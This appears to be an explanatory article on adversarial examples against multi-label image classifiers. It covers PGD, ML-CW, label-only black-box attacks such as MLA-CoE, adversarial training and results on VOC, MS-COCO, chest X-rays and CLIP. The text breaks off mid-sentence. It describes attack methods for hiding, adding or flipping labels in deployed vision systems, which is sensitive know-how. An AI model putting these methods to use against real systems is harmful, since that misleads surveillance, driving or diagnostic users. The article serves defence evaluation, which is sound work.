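# Defending multi-label image classifiers against adversarial examples without randomized smoothing

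## Multi-label classification and adversarial examples

A multi-label image classifier tries to identify everything in an image that appears on a fixed list of labels. A street photograph may show a person, a dog and a bicycle, and a CT scan may show several conditions. Companies use these models in video surveillance, self-driving cars and retail checkouts, where a missing or invented label can do harm and someone may want to cause such an error. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, to make the model err. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

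### From scores to a set of labels

*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. With L possible labels, the truth about an image is a list of L zeros and ones, with a 1 for each label that applies, and the classifier outputs L numbers between 0 and 1. Twenty labels allow 2²⁰ different answers, a little over a million, compared with 20 for a single-label classifier.

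The model is normally a neural network whose last layer produces one raw score, the logit z, for each label. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of passing each logit separately through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get that label's probability p. This turns the task into a series of yes/no questions. A decision rule then uses the probabilities to choose a set of labels. A threshold rule keeps every label whose probability exceeds a fixed value; *PatchCT* (2023), a typical classifier paper, uses 0.5. A top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their values.

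Single-label models use a softmax instead, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all labels, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose "person", "dog" and "bicycle" all have a logit of 3. Separate sigmoids give each of them a probability of 0.95, while a softmax can give each at most a third. Under a softmax, one label's probability can rise only if others fall, and an attacker who wants to remove "dog" from the prediction has to push another label above it. In a multi-label model with a threshold of 0.5, the attacker only has to push "dog" below the threshold, and no other label has to rise.

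### Precision, recall and average precision

Take one image with three true labels, and suppose the model gives these probabilities, with every other label below 0.1:

| Label | In the image? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| person | yes | 0.97 |
| dog | yes | 0.81 |
| car | no | 0.62 |
| chair | no | 0.55 |
| bicycle | yes | 0.34 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model returns person, dog, car and chair. Two of these are true positives (TP) and two are false positives (FP). The missing bicycle is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of returned labels that are correct, TP/(TP + FP) = 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of true labels that the model returned, TP/(TP + FN) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is about 0.57 here. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the bicycle, which raises recall to 1, precision to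 0.60 and F1 to 0.75. A top-3 rule would return person, dog and car, and all three measures would be 0.67.

A top-k rule limits precision. If an image has one true label and the model must return three labels, precision on that image cannot exceed one third.

Researchers report these measures over a whole test set in two ways. The "overall" versions pool the counts from all labels and images, so common labels dominate them. The "per-class" versions compute each label's figure and average them, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one like "person". Plain accuracy on the yes/no questions would be nearly useless, because images in the MS-COCO benchmark have about three true labels out of 80, and a model that never returned any label would be right on 96% of the questions.

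The main metric is usually mean average precision (mAP), which needs no threshold. Average precision for one label, say "dog", is computed from a list of all test images ranked by their "dog" probability. At each point in the list, recall is the share of all dog images found so far, and precision is the share of images so far that contain a dog. Average precision summarises precision across the range of recall, and mAP is its mean over all labels. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, define average precision as the mean of the precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), using at each level the highest precision at that recall or above. If two of five images contain dogs and they rank first and third, this precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 2/3 after that, so the average precision is about 0.85.

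Because mAP depends only on the ranking, it can stay the same even when a classifier fails in a way that a user would notice at once. If every image's "dog" probability fell to a tenth of its former value, the average precision for "dog" would not change, but no image would pass a threshold of 0.5. A robustness study that reports only mAP cannot rule out this kind of failure.

### Training losses and benchmarks

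A loss function measures how wrong the model's probabilities are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The standard choice is binary cross-entropy, which averages one term per label:

−(1/L) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if label i applies and 0 if it does not. The loss increases as the predicted probability gets closer to 0 for a label that applies, or closer to 1 for one that does not.

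Absent labels vastly outnumber present ones, so they can dominate the loss. An average MS-COCO training image has 2.94 present labels and 77.06 absent ones, according to *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (2022). Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of 77 absent labels and 0.5 to each of three present ones. Before averaging, the absent labels contribute about 8.1 to the loss and the present ones about 2.1, even though the model still has to learn the present ones.

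Ben-Baruch and colleagues designed the asymmetric loss to correct this. A present label contributes −(1 − p)^a · log p and an absent one −q^b · log(1 − q), where q = max(p − m, 0). The exponents a and b shrink the contribution of labels that the model already gets right, and the margin m removes absent labels with very low probabilities. With the recommended values, a = 0, b = 4 and m = 0.05, an absent label with a predicted probability of 0.1 contributes almost nothing, while one at 0.9 contributes about 1.0, compared with 2.3 under cross-entropy. On MS-COCO, the asymmetric loss reached 86.6% mAP, compared with 84.0% for cross-entropy. It has since become popular, and the choice of loss affects attacks as well as training.

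Three collections of photographs serve as the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Labels | Images | Average true labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 9,963 | about 1.5 |
| MS-COCO 2014 | 80 | 122,218 | 2.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 269,648 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

Published averages for VOC differ, with some papers giving 2.5, because the images contain more objects than image-level labels. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) provides counts for the training half, whose 5,011 images contain 12,608 objects, or 2.5 each. The image-level labels add up to only 7,306, or 1.46 per image, because an image with three cars gets the label "car" only once. Under a top-3 rule, even a perfect model could therefore average no more than about 49% precision on those images.

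The average number of labels per image in NUS-WIDE depends on which images a study keeps. Many of the photographs show none of the 81 concepts, and *Love Thy Neighbors* (2015), which discarded those, found an average of 2.4. Some Flickr links to the original photographs also no longer work, and Ben-Baruch and colleagues could download only about 220,000 images. Two studies that report results on NUS-WIDE may therefore have used different test images.

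MS-COCO is the hardest of the three datasets in common use. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) presents pictures chosen to show objects in their natural surroundings, with plenty of context. VOC and MS-COCO remain standard; *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026), for example, reports mAP on both.

### What an attacker may change

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image, close to the original, for which a human annotator's label stays the same but the model's label changes. For a multi-label model, that change can range from one lost label to an entirely new set.

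A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The limit on the size of the change is the perturbation budget, written ε for attacks and R for certificates. It is meaningful only with a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

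Budgets in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are easy to confuse, but they permit very different changes to an image. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, the resolution in Ben-Baruch and colleagues' main experiments, has 602,112 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by one grey level, 1/255, is an ℓ∞ change of about 0.004, and few people would see it. The same shift has an ℓ2 length of about 3.0. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would rule it out, but would allow a single value to change by half the full range.

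In a patch attack, the attacker may change every pixel inside one small region by any amount, but none outside it. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, describe the attacked image as the original outside the region and arbitrary content inside it. Since the region can lie anywhere, a defender has to consider every position. A patch is usually visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on an object without access to the image file. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes such physical attacks, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs.

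### How attackers search

Within a budget there are far too many possible images to try, so attackers follow the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the model's loss fastest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its ℓ∞ version as

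x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image, computes the gradient of the loss, and changes every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and the attacker repeats the cycle. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε instead. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and scales down the total change whenever its ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget. For a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels inside the region.

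To check whether PGD is strong enough to serve as a test, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images of digits and objects. The attacks ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they granted that there might be isolated images with much higher losses that such methods would not find. They tested only single-label models.

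An attacker on a multi-label classifier also has to choose which loss to maximize. If the model was trained with the asymmetric loss, an absent label with a probability below 0.05 has zero gradient, so maximizing the training loss gives the attacker no direction for making the model predict that label. Binary cross-entropy still provides one. A test that reuses the training loss can therefore overstate the model's robustness.

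PGD requires a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's internals, can submit images and learn from the returned scores or labels. According to NIST, this often takes fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target model.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. NIST counts it as a form of white-box attack, but access to a model's weights does not by itself make an attack adaptive. If a defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attacker who runs ordinary PGD on the classifier alone has not tested the defence. An adaptive attacker would look for a change to the image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

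### Measured and proven robustness

An empirical defence is one whose robustness researchers measure by attacking it. NIST describes a history of defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial images generated during training, is the main empirical method that NIST still considers resilient.

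A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model, including one not yet invented, can reduce performance on an input below a stated level. Jacob and colleagues express this as an inequality in which the prediction's score, such as the number of true labels it contains, is at least τ for every image the attacker could produce from the original.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case recall, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the best known attack cuts recall to 0.6 and a certificate guarantees 0.4, the worst case lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The gap may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both. The comparison works only if both results are for the same model, images and threat model. A certificate also guarantees nothing about perturbations outside its budget. For example, a patch that covers 1% of a 448 by 448 image and turns black pixels white has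 an ℓ2 length of about 78, so a certificate for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 doesn't cover it.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to obtain certificates for large networks. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote shares only by a limited amount, because the noisy copies of the attacked image closely resemble those of the original. If the winner's lead is larger than that amount, no attack within the allowed size can change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used Gaussian noise to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large single-label benchmark, against every change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. The classifier has to work on noisy images, which usually reduces its accuracy, and each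 prediction requires many runs of the network. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, extended the method from a single winning label to a set of labels.

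## What an attacker can do to a set of labels

An attacker who fools a single-label classifier replaces one label with another. A multi-label classifier can fail in many more ways, and an attacker may want a specific one. Let Y be the set of labels the model returns for the original image, and Y′ the set it returns for the attacked image. Each kind of failure is then a condition on Y′.

Before an attack, a model with MS-COCO's 80 labels might correctly identify a person, a bicycle and a car in a street photograph.

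| Failure | Condition | Example of Y′ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one label | Y′ is Y without one label | bicycle, car | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Hiding all labels | Y′ is empty | none | undefined | 0 |
| Adding labels | Y′ contains all of Y and more | person, bicycle, car, stop sign | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Replacing the set | Y′ is not empty and shares nothing with Y | boat, bench, dog | 0 | 0 |
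| Changing chosen labels | labels in a set A flip, labels in a set B stay | bicycle, car, dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is the general case. The attacker picks a set A of labels to flip and a set B to hold fixed, and ignores any others. In the example, A contains "person" and "dog", and B contains the other 78 labels. To hide only the person, the attacker would put "person" in A and every other label in B. An untargeted attack has the weakest goal because it succeeds if any label changes.

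A defence can stop one of these failures but not another. An alarm that goes off whenever the model returns no labels would catch an attacker who removes every label from the street scene, but not one who removes only the person label. A limit of ten labels per image would catch an attacker who adds dozens of false labels, but would miss every example in the table.

Some defences against one failure make another easier. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 makes it harder for an attacker to hide a label but easier to add a false one. If "person" has a logit of 3, the attacker has to lower it by 5.2 instead of 3 to hide it. But if "stop sign" is absent and has a logit of −3, the attacker has to raise it by only 0.8 instead of 3 to make the model report it. At the extreme, a model that returned all 80 labels for every photograph would have perfect recall under any attack. Calling a multi-label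 classifier robust therefore means little without specifying which failure it resists.

### Flipping chosen labels

The sets A and B come from *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019), the first study of targeted multi-label attacks. In one example, a spammer wants a filter to miss the spam in an image but still recognise the image as scenery, so that the system recommends it to people who like scenery.

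The attacked model was an Inception v3 network with one sigmoid output for each of VOC's 20 labels. Its mAP was 92% on VOC 2007 and 93% on VOC 2012. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and looked for a small change that met the goal, with no fixed limit on the change's size. The experiments used only images on which the model had every label right.

Two attacks matter most for later work, ML-CW and Rank II. ML-CW adds a penalty for each label that is on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold for the attacker, and balances these penalties against the size of the change to the image. Rank II ignores the threshold and tries to put the labels in the order the attacker wants.

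In the main test, the researchers picked one present and one absent label at random in each of 1,000 images, and tried to flip both while holding the other 18 fixed. On VOC 2007, ML-CW failed to flip 5% of the target labels and changed 0.4% of the labels meant to stay fixed. The root-mean-square change to a pixel value was about 2.4 grey levels out of 255. These rates are per label, so depending on how the failures were spread across images, the attack may have fully succeeded on anywhere from about 83% to 95% of them. One-step attacks failed to flip around 90% of the target labels, so they are a very easy test for a defence.

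Flipping all 20 labels at once was harder and less predictable. ML-CW left 55% of them unflipped on VOC 2007 but only 5% on VOC 2012, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate. On VOC 2007, Rank II left 88% of the labels on their original side of the threshold but put 93% of the label pairs in the attacker's order. The attack mostly failed against a threshold rule, but it would have done great damage under a top-k rule, where only the order counts. *TkML-AP* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced attacks designed specifically for top-k models, which reduced the performance of leading models on VOC and MS-COCO. Under a top-k rule, an attacker cannot hide a label without another one taking its place.

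Song and colleagues also tried to hide "person", the most common label, in 100 images that each had at least one other label. ML-CW succeeded in 93% of them. Rank II succeeded in all of them without changing any other label, though it needed a change about three times as large. Adding "sheep", the rarest label, worked in 92% and 85% of images respectively. (JPEG compression undid much of the effect of both attacks.)

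Holding the other labels fixed takes deliberate effort, because an attack on one model can also affect even a separate model given the same photograph. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues found that an attack on a gender classifier cut the accuracy of a separate glasses classifier from 98.69% to 88.42%.

### Hiding everything and showing everything

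*Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the goal of making a classifier return no labels. A camera system under this attack would report that a street was empty.

An attacker can often hide all of an image's labels without access to the model's internals. In *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted eight standard black-box attacks, three that use the model's scores and five that use only its predicted labels. They tested them on two classifiers that recur in this literature: ML-GCN, which represents relations between labels as a graph, and ML-LIW, Song and colleagues' Inception model. Most of the attacks hid every label in more than 60% of cases on ML-GCN and in more than 30% on ML-LIW. The attacks were not effective at flipping every label.

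The opposite goal is to make the model report things that are not there, as many as possible. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, ran nine white-box attacks against ML-GCN and ML-LIW on four datasets. For most attacks they used up to 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, with 1.2 to 1.6 true labels each on average. They counted an attack as successful once the model returned a given number of labels, starting at two and ending with every label in the dataset. The hardest version gave these success rates for PGD, for MI-FGSM (a relative of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next) and for ML-CW:

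| Model | Dataset | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN | VOC 2007 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN | VOC 2012 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| ML-GCN | NUS-WIDE | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| ML-GCN | MS-COCO | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2007 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2012 | 53.3% | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| ML-LIW | NUS-WIDE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-LIW | MS-COCO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

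The zeros in the last two rows do not establish robustness, because they depend on the definition of success. When 65 labels were enough to count as success, ML-CW succeeded on every image in both datasets, and a prediction with 65 labels is no more useful than one with 80. The choice of attack matters just as much. Testing ML-GCN on NUS-WIDE with PGD alone would have suggested that no attack could make it return every label, but ML-CW did so on almost every image.

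The three attacks did not have equal budgets, however. MI-FGSM took steps five times as large as PGD's, and ML-CW has no fixed limit. Van Thiel writes in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* that an attacker who uses ML-CW to flip as many labels as possible leaves visible traces in the image. Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that an attacker can fill the label set, but not that a viewer would miss the changes.

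Van Thiel studied how many labels an attacker can flip within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Other researchers have used this number in a measure of how attackable a whole model is. Targeting every label at once was inefficient. In one MS-COCO example with a budget of 0.02, 14 of the 80 labels ended with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, so the attack had used some of its budget on them without flipping them. Targeting a suitable subset of labels flipped up to 131% more labels with the same budget. Labels that started near the threshold were generally the easiest to flip, and absent labels that are common in the training data tended to start nearer to it. A defence that seems to withstand a small budget may only have been tested against an attack that targeted too many labels.

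### Why changing some labels conflicts with keeping the rest

An attacker who wants to flip some labels and keep the others must do both with one change to the image. The obvious approach is to follow the gradient of the sum of two terms, one that rewards errors on the target labels and one that penalises errors on all the others.

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, found that the gradients of these two terms are often strongly negatively correlated, meaning that the direction that best flips the target labels is close to the opposite of the one that best keeps the other labels unchanged. They measured this on Open Images, which has 9,600 labels, for target sets of one, three and five labels.

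They suspect that the cause is correlations the model learns in training. Suppose cars and traffic lights often appear together in the training photographs, and the model learns to treat some image features as evidence for both. An attacker who weakens those features lowers both scores. To remove "car" and keep "traffic light", the attacker has to both weaken and preserve the same features.

Suppose the two preferred directions each have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.8. A step of length 1 along their sum then makes only 32% as much progress on the target labels as a step of the same length chosen for the target labels alone.

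Mahmood and Elhamifar reduced this cost by asking for less. The summed objective tries to make the model more certain about the protected labels, which the attacker doesn't need. Their version only requires that the total loss on those labels stay the same, so it removes from each step the part that would change that loss. In the example above, progress on the targets rises from 32% to 60%. (The method also flips any labels that known relations tie to the target, such as "car" when the target is "vehicle".)

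The gain was clearest on NUS-WIDE with ML-Decoder, an attention-based classifier. With one target label and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the researchers obtained these results:

| Attack | Images with the target flipped | Unrelated labels also flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other labels | 98.8% | 4.1% |
| Adds a term to protect them | 73.6% | 1.0% |
| Holds their total loss constant | 95.1% | 1.1% |

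Attacks can still flip their target despite this conflict. On VOC, all three attacks flipped a single target label in at least 99% of images on each of three classifiers. On Open Images, with a budget of 0.05, the success rate of the summed attack dropped sharply as the number of target labels rose from one to five. With five targets, the attack that ignored the other labels flipped only 0.87% of the unrelated ones, but Open Images has so many labels that this meant about 80 false or missing labels per image.

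Testing with the summed objective can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attack may fail because the attacker's two aims cancelled each other out, and a better-designed attack on the same model may still succeed.

These attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, but an attacker can also prepare reusable ones in advance. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) learned one perturbation per label and added together those for the labels they wanted to flip. With 25 labels, 25 perturbations cover all 53,130 possible target sets of five. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the combinations performed about as well as perturbations learned separately for each target set.

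### Attackers who see only the labels

Many deployed systems return only a list of labels. An attacker then has no gradient or scores, and can't tell whether a small change has moved "bicycle" closer to the threshold, because the output stays the same until the label disappears. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) presents a much stronger attack for this situation. The goal was to hide one randomly chosen label and keep all the others.

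In attacks of this type, the attacker usually starts from a heavily altered image that already meets the goal and brings it closer to the original, checking with each query that the classifier still returns the desired label set. MLA-CoE splits the alteration into groups of pixel values and reduces each group in turn, which makes a search over 602,112 values manageable.

It was compared with two earlier attacks, ML-LBA and ML-BA, from *Multilabel black box adversarial attacks only with predicted labels*. The tests used 100 images from each dataset, all with at least two labels, and allowed 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 change of up to 38.8.

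| Model | Dataset | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN | VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN | VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

Each row covers only 100 images, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but MLA-CoE leads its closest rival by 33 to 43 points. Defenders can no longer rely on hiding the model's scores to prevent a precise attack.

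The budget was generous, though, since an ℓ2 length of 38.8 at this resolution equals a shift of about 13 grey levels in every pixel value. MLA-CoE's successful changes were smaller, with average lengths between 13.5 and 18.6, but they were concentrated. The largest change to any single pixel value averaged about half the full range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 would rule out. These changes are also far outside the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues used for their certificate on ImageNet.

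### What an evaluation should report

A test of a defence should first state which labels the attacker aims to flip and which to hold fixed. It should also give the rest of the threat model and, for a black-box attack, the number of queries. Hiding one label, hiding all of them and adding false ones need separate tests, since a defence's success against one implies little about the others.

The main result should be the share of images on which the attacker achieved the whole goal. The shares of target labels flipped and of other labels disturbed should be reported with it, because they show whether a failed attack missed its target or caused side effects. These averages depend on which images are included. Mahmood and Elhamifar averaged side effects over successful attacks only, and Chen and colleagues did the same for the size of the image change in *MLA-CoE*. On ML-LIW with VOC 2007, ML-BA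 appeared to need smaller changes than MLA-CoE, but its average came from only 14 images.

Evaluations should report precision, recall and the average number of returned labels alongside mAP, for both clean and attacked images. Plain accuracy is not enough, because replacing all three true labels in the street scene with false ones changes only six of the 80 yes/no answers and leaves accuracy at 92.5%. If the defence can refuse to answer, evaluations should also report the share of clean images it refuses, since a defence that refuses every image never returns a wrong label.

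An image should count as robust only if every attack in the test failed on it. Against ML-LIW, ML-CW was far better than MI-FGSM at showing every label on VOC 2007 but far worse on VOC 2012, so testing with either attack alone would have given a misleading estimate of that model's robustness.

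## Adversarial training and input compression

Adversarial training has the best record of any empirical defence on single-label models, so it is the natural first choice for multi-label models too. Cleaning each image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression, takes less computation because it requires no retraining. Researchers have tried both approaches on multi-label classifiers only a few times, and the published tests provide little evidence about attacks on one chosen label.

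### The training objective

Adversarial training combines two optimisation problems. For a multi-label model with weights θ, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ℓ( pᵢ(x + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here x is a training image, δ is the attacker's change, pᵢ is the model's probability for label i, and E is the average over the training data. The term ℓ is the binary cross-entropy for one label with true value yᵢ. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization.

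Suppose the training image is a street photograph with a person, a bicycle and a car, and the model has MS-COCO's 80 labels. One training step then works as follows:

1. The defender adds a small random change to the image, within the budget ε.
2. With the weights held fixed, the defender runs several PGD steps. Each step changes the image to raise the summed loss, which means lowering the scores of the three true labels and raising those of the 77 absent ones.
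3. The defender computes the loss on the attacked image, still using person, bicycle and car as the correct answer.
4. The defender adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one. Many defenders also include the clean image in the loss to limit the drop in accuracy on clean images.

Steps 2 and 3 can use different losses, although most researchers use the same one for both, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). A good reason to use different losses for multi-label models is that the asymmetric loss gives an attack no gradient for adding labels with very low probabilities. The defender could attack with binary cross-entropy and update the weights with the asymmetric loss.

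However, a poorly chosen attack loss can cause gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become too small or misleading for an attacker to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. In the same single-label study, training against attacks that used a margin loss (one based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels) produced noticeable masking. A famous earlier case is a defence called defensive distillation. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to below 0.5%, while shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner later broke it with a loss whose gradients did not vanish.

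### Attacking one label or all of them

An untargeted attack on a single-label classifier only has to make some wrong label score higher than the correct one. In adversarial training for a multi-label classifier, the defender must choose whether the attack that generates the training images should raise the loss summed over all labels or only the loss on one label or a subset. These choices can produce very different images.

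As an example, suppose an image has only two pixel values, x = (0, 1), and two labels both apply to it. Their logits are w₁·x and w₂·x, where w₁ = (1, 0.4) and w₂ = (−1, 0.4). The model returns a label if its logit is above 0, or equivalently if its probability is above 0.5. Both logits are 0.4, so the model gets both labels right. The attacker can change the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

Increasing the second pixel value raises both logits, while increasing the first raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. When the attacker adds the two losses, their gradients cancel in the first pixel value and reinforce each other in the second. The change that maximises the sum is (0, −0.5), which lowers both logits to 0.2 but flips neither label.

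An attacker who targets only label 1 moves the image in the direction opposite to w₁. Since w₁ has length 1.08, a step of length 0.5 lowers the first logit by 0.54, to about −0.14, and the classifier no longer predicts the label.

| Change to the image | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Summed loss | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.03 | both |
| Maximises the summed loss: (0, −0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | both |
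| Attacks label 1 alone: (−0.46, −0.19) | −0.14 | 0.79 | 1.14 | only label 2 |

The harmless change has the higher summed loss, so an evaluator who used only the summed attack would report 100% recall under attack, when the true worst case is 50%.

The choice of attack also affects what the model learns. The first pixel of the summed attack's image, (0, 0.5), is zero, so a training step on it increases each label's second weight but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose the defender instead trains on two attacked images, one for each label. With a learning rate of 1, the combined step increases the second weights and also reduces the magnitude of the first weights, which the single-label attacks exploit, by about 0.10. If the first weights stayed at 1 and −1, the second weights would have to reach about 0.58 before every single-label attack failed, whereas the summed attack already fails at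 0.4.

Training on the summed objective can still protect a model if it reduces the loss far enough. A flipped label adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, so no label can flip if the highest sum an attacker can reach is below 0.69. With 80 labels, meeting this condition requires an average loss below 0.009 per label under the worst attack, which is very demanding.

It is unclear how often real labels conflict as they do in this example. Mahmood and Elhamifar's results suggest that many labels share evidence, so a change that flips one tends to flip others too. A summed attack works well on such labels and is most likely to fail where evidence for one true label counts against another.

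The safest training attack would target every label separately and keep the worst result, but with ten steps per attack, 80 labels need 800 gradient computations per image instead of ten. Attacking only the labels that are present would cut this to about 30 for an average MS-COCO image, but would train the model only against attacks that hide labels, not those that add them. Picking a random label at each training step takes no more computation than the summed attack, but it attacks each label less often. Developers of object detectors face a similar choice, and *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) includes a version that attacks class by class. Another option, transfer regularisation, leaves the attack unchanged and penalises the features through which a change spreads between labels.

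### Evidence from chest X-rays

The most direct test of the multi-label objective comes from chest X-ray diagnosis, where one image can show several conditions. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021), a slight change to one X-ray made the undefended classifier CheXNet wrongly report a hernia with 92% probability and a mass with 98%.

Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They used six of its 14 labels: "no finding" and five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. After six epochs on clean images alone, they trained on both clean and attacked images, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 in the loss. They generated the attacked images with ten-step PGD, which maximised binary cross-entropy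 over all six labels together within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with a given condition gets a higher score for it than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Adversarial training cost almost nothing on clean images, with an average AUC of 0.876 compared with 0.878 for ordinary training. Under attack, the defended model gave these results:

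| Attack | Full access to the defended model | Transferred from an undefended DenseNet-121 | Transferred from an undefended ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| FGSM (one step) | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.840 |

The study does not give a separate test budget for these figures. The tests probably used the training budget of 4/255, in which case the defended model kept most of its accuracy against changes of up to four grey levels.

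It is hard to say how much of this is due to the defence, because Rao and colleagues report no directly comparable result for the undefended model at 4/255. The undefended DenseNet had an AUC of 0.027 under PGD, meaning that the attack almost completely reversed its rankings, but that test used a budget of 0.3, about 19 times as large. They found that the defended model's AUC fell sharply as the budget grew.

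The white-box attacks in the table also appear weaker than they could have been. An attacker with full access should do much better than one who relies on transfer from a different model. But MI-FGSM did as much damage when transferred from an undefended ResNet-50 as it did with full access, and the one-step attack did more damage by transfer than with full access. Gradient masking or poorly chosen attack settings can cause this pattern.

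None of the results cover an attacker who wants to hide one condition and leave the rest of the report unchanged. Rao and colleagues tried several targeted attacks, including Song and colleagues' methods, but the attacks performed poorly on these images. They suggested that the attacks were too weak, or that methods developed for single-label models did not suit the task. The attacks' failure does not show that the classifier was robust. An AUC averaged over six labels also doesn't measure how often all the findings for an X-ray stayed correct.

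Attacks on chest X-ray models have since become more varied. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a text-guided generative image model, and training against small ℓ∞ changes does not guarantee robustness to such attacks.

### Robust CLIP models on MS-COCO

The best recent evidence on ordinary photographs concerns CLIP, a model with separate encoders that turn images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for matching images and captions. To classify an image, the user writes a short description for each label, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP scores the label by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the description's. CLIP can do this for labels it was never trained to classify, which is called zero-shot classification.

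Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, compared plain CLIP with six versions that had gone through adversarial fine-tuning, which means adversarial training that starts from an already trained model. Only the image encoder changed. The methods differ in what they require of an attacked image's vector:

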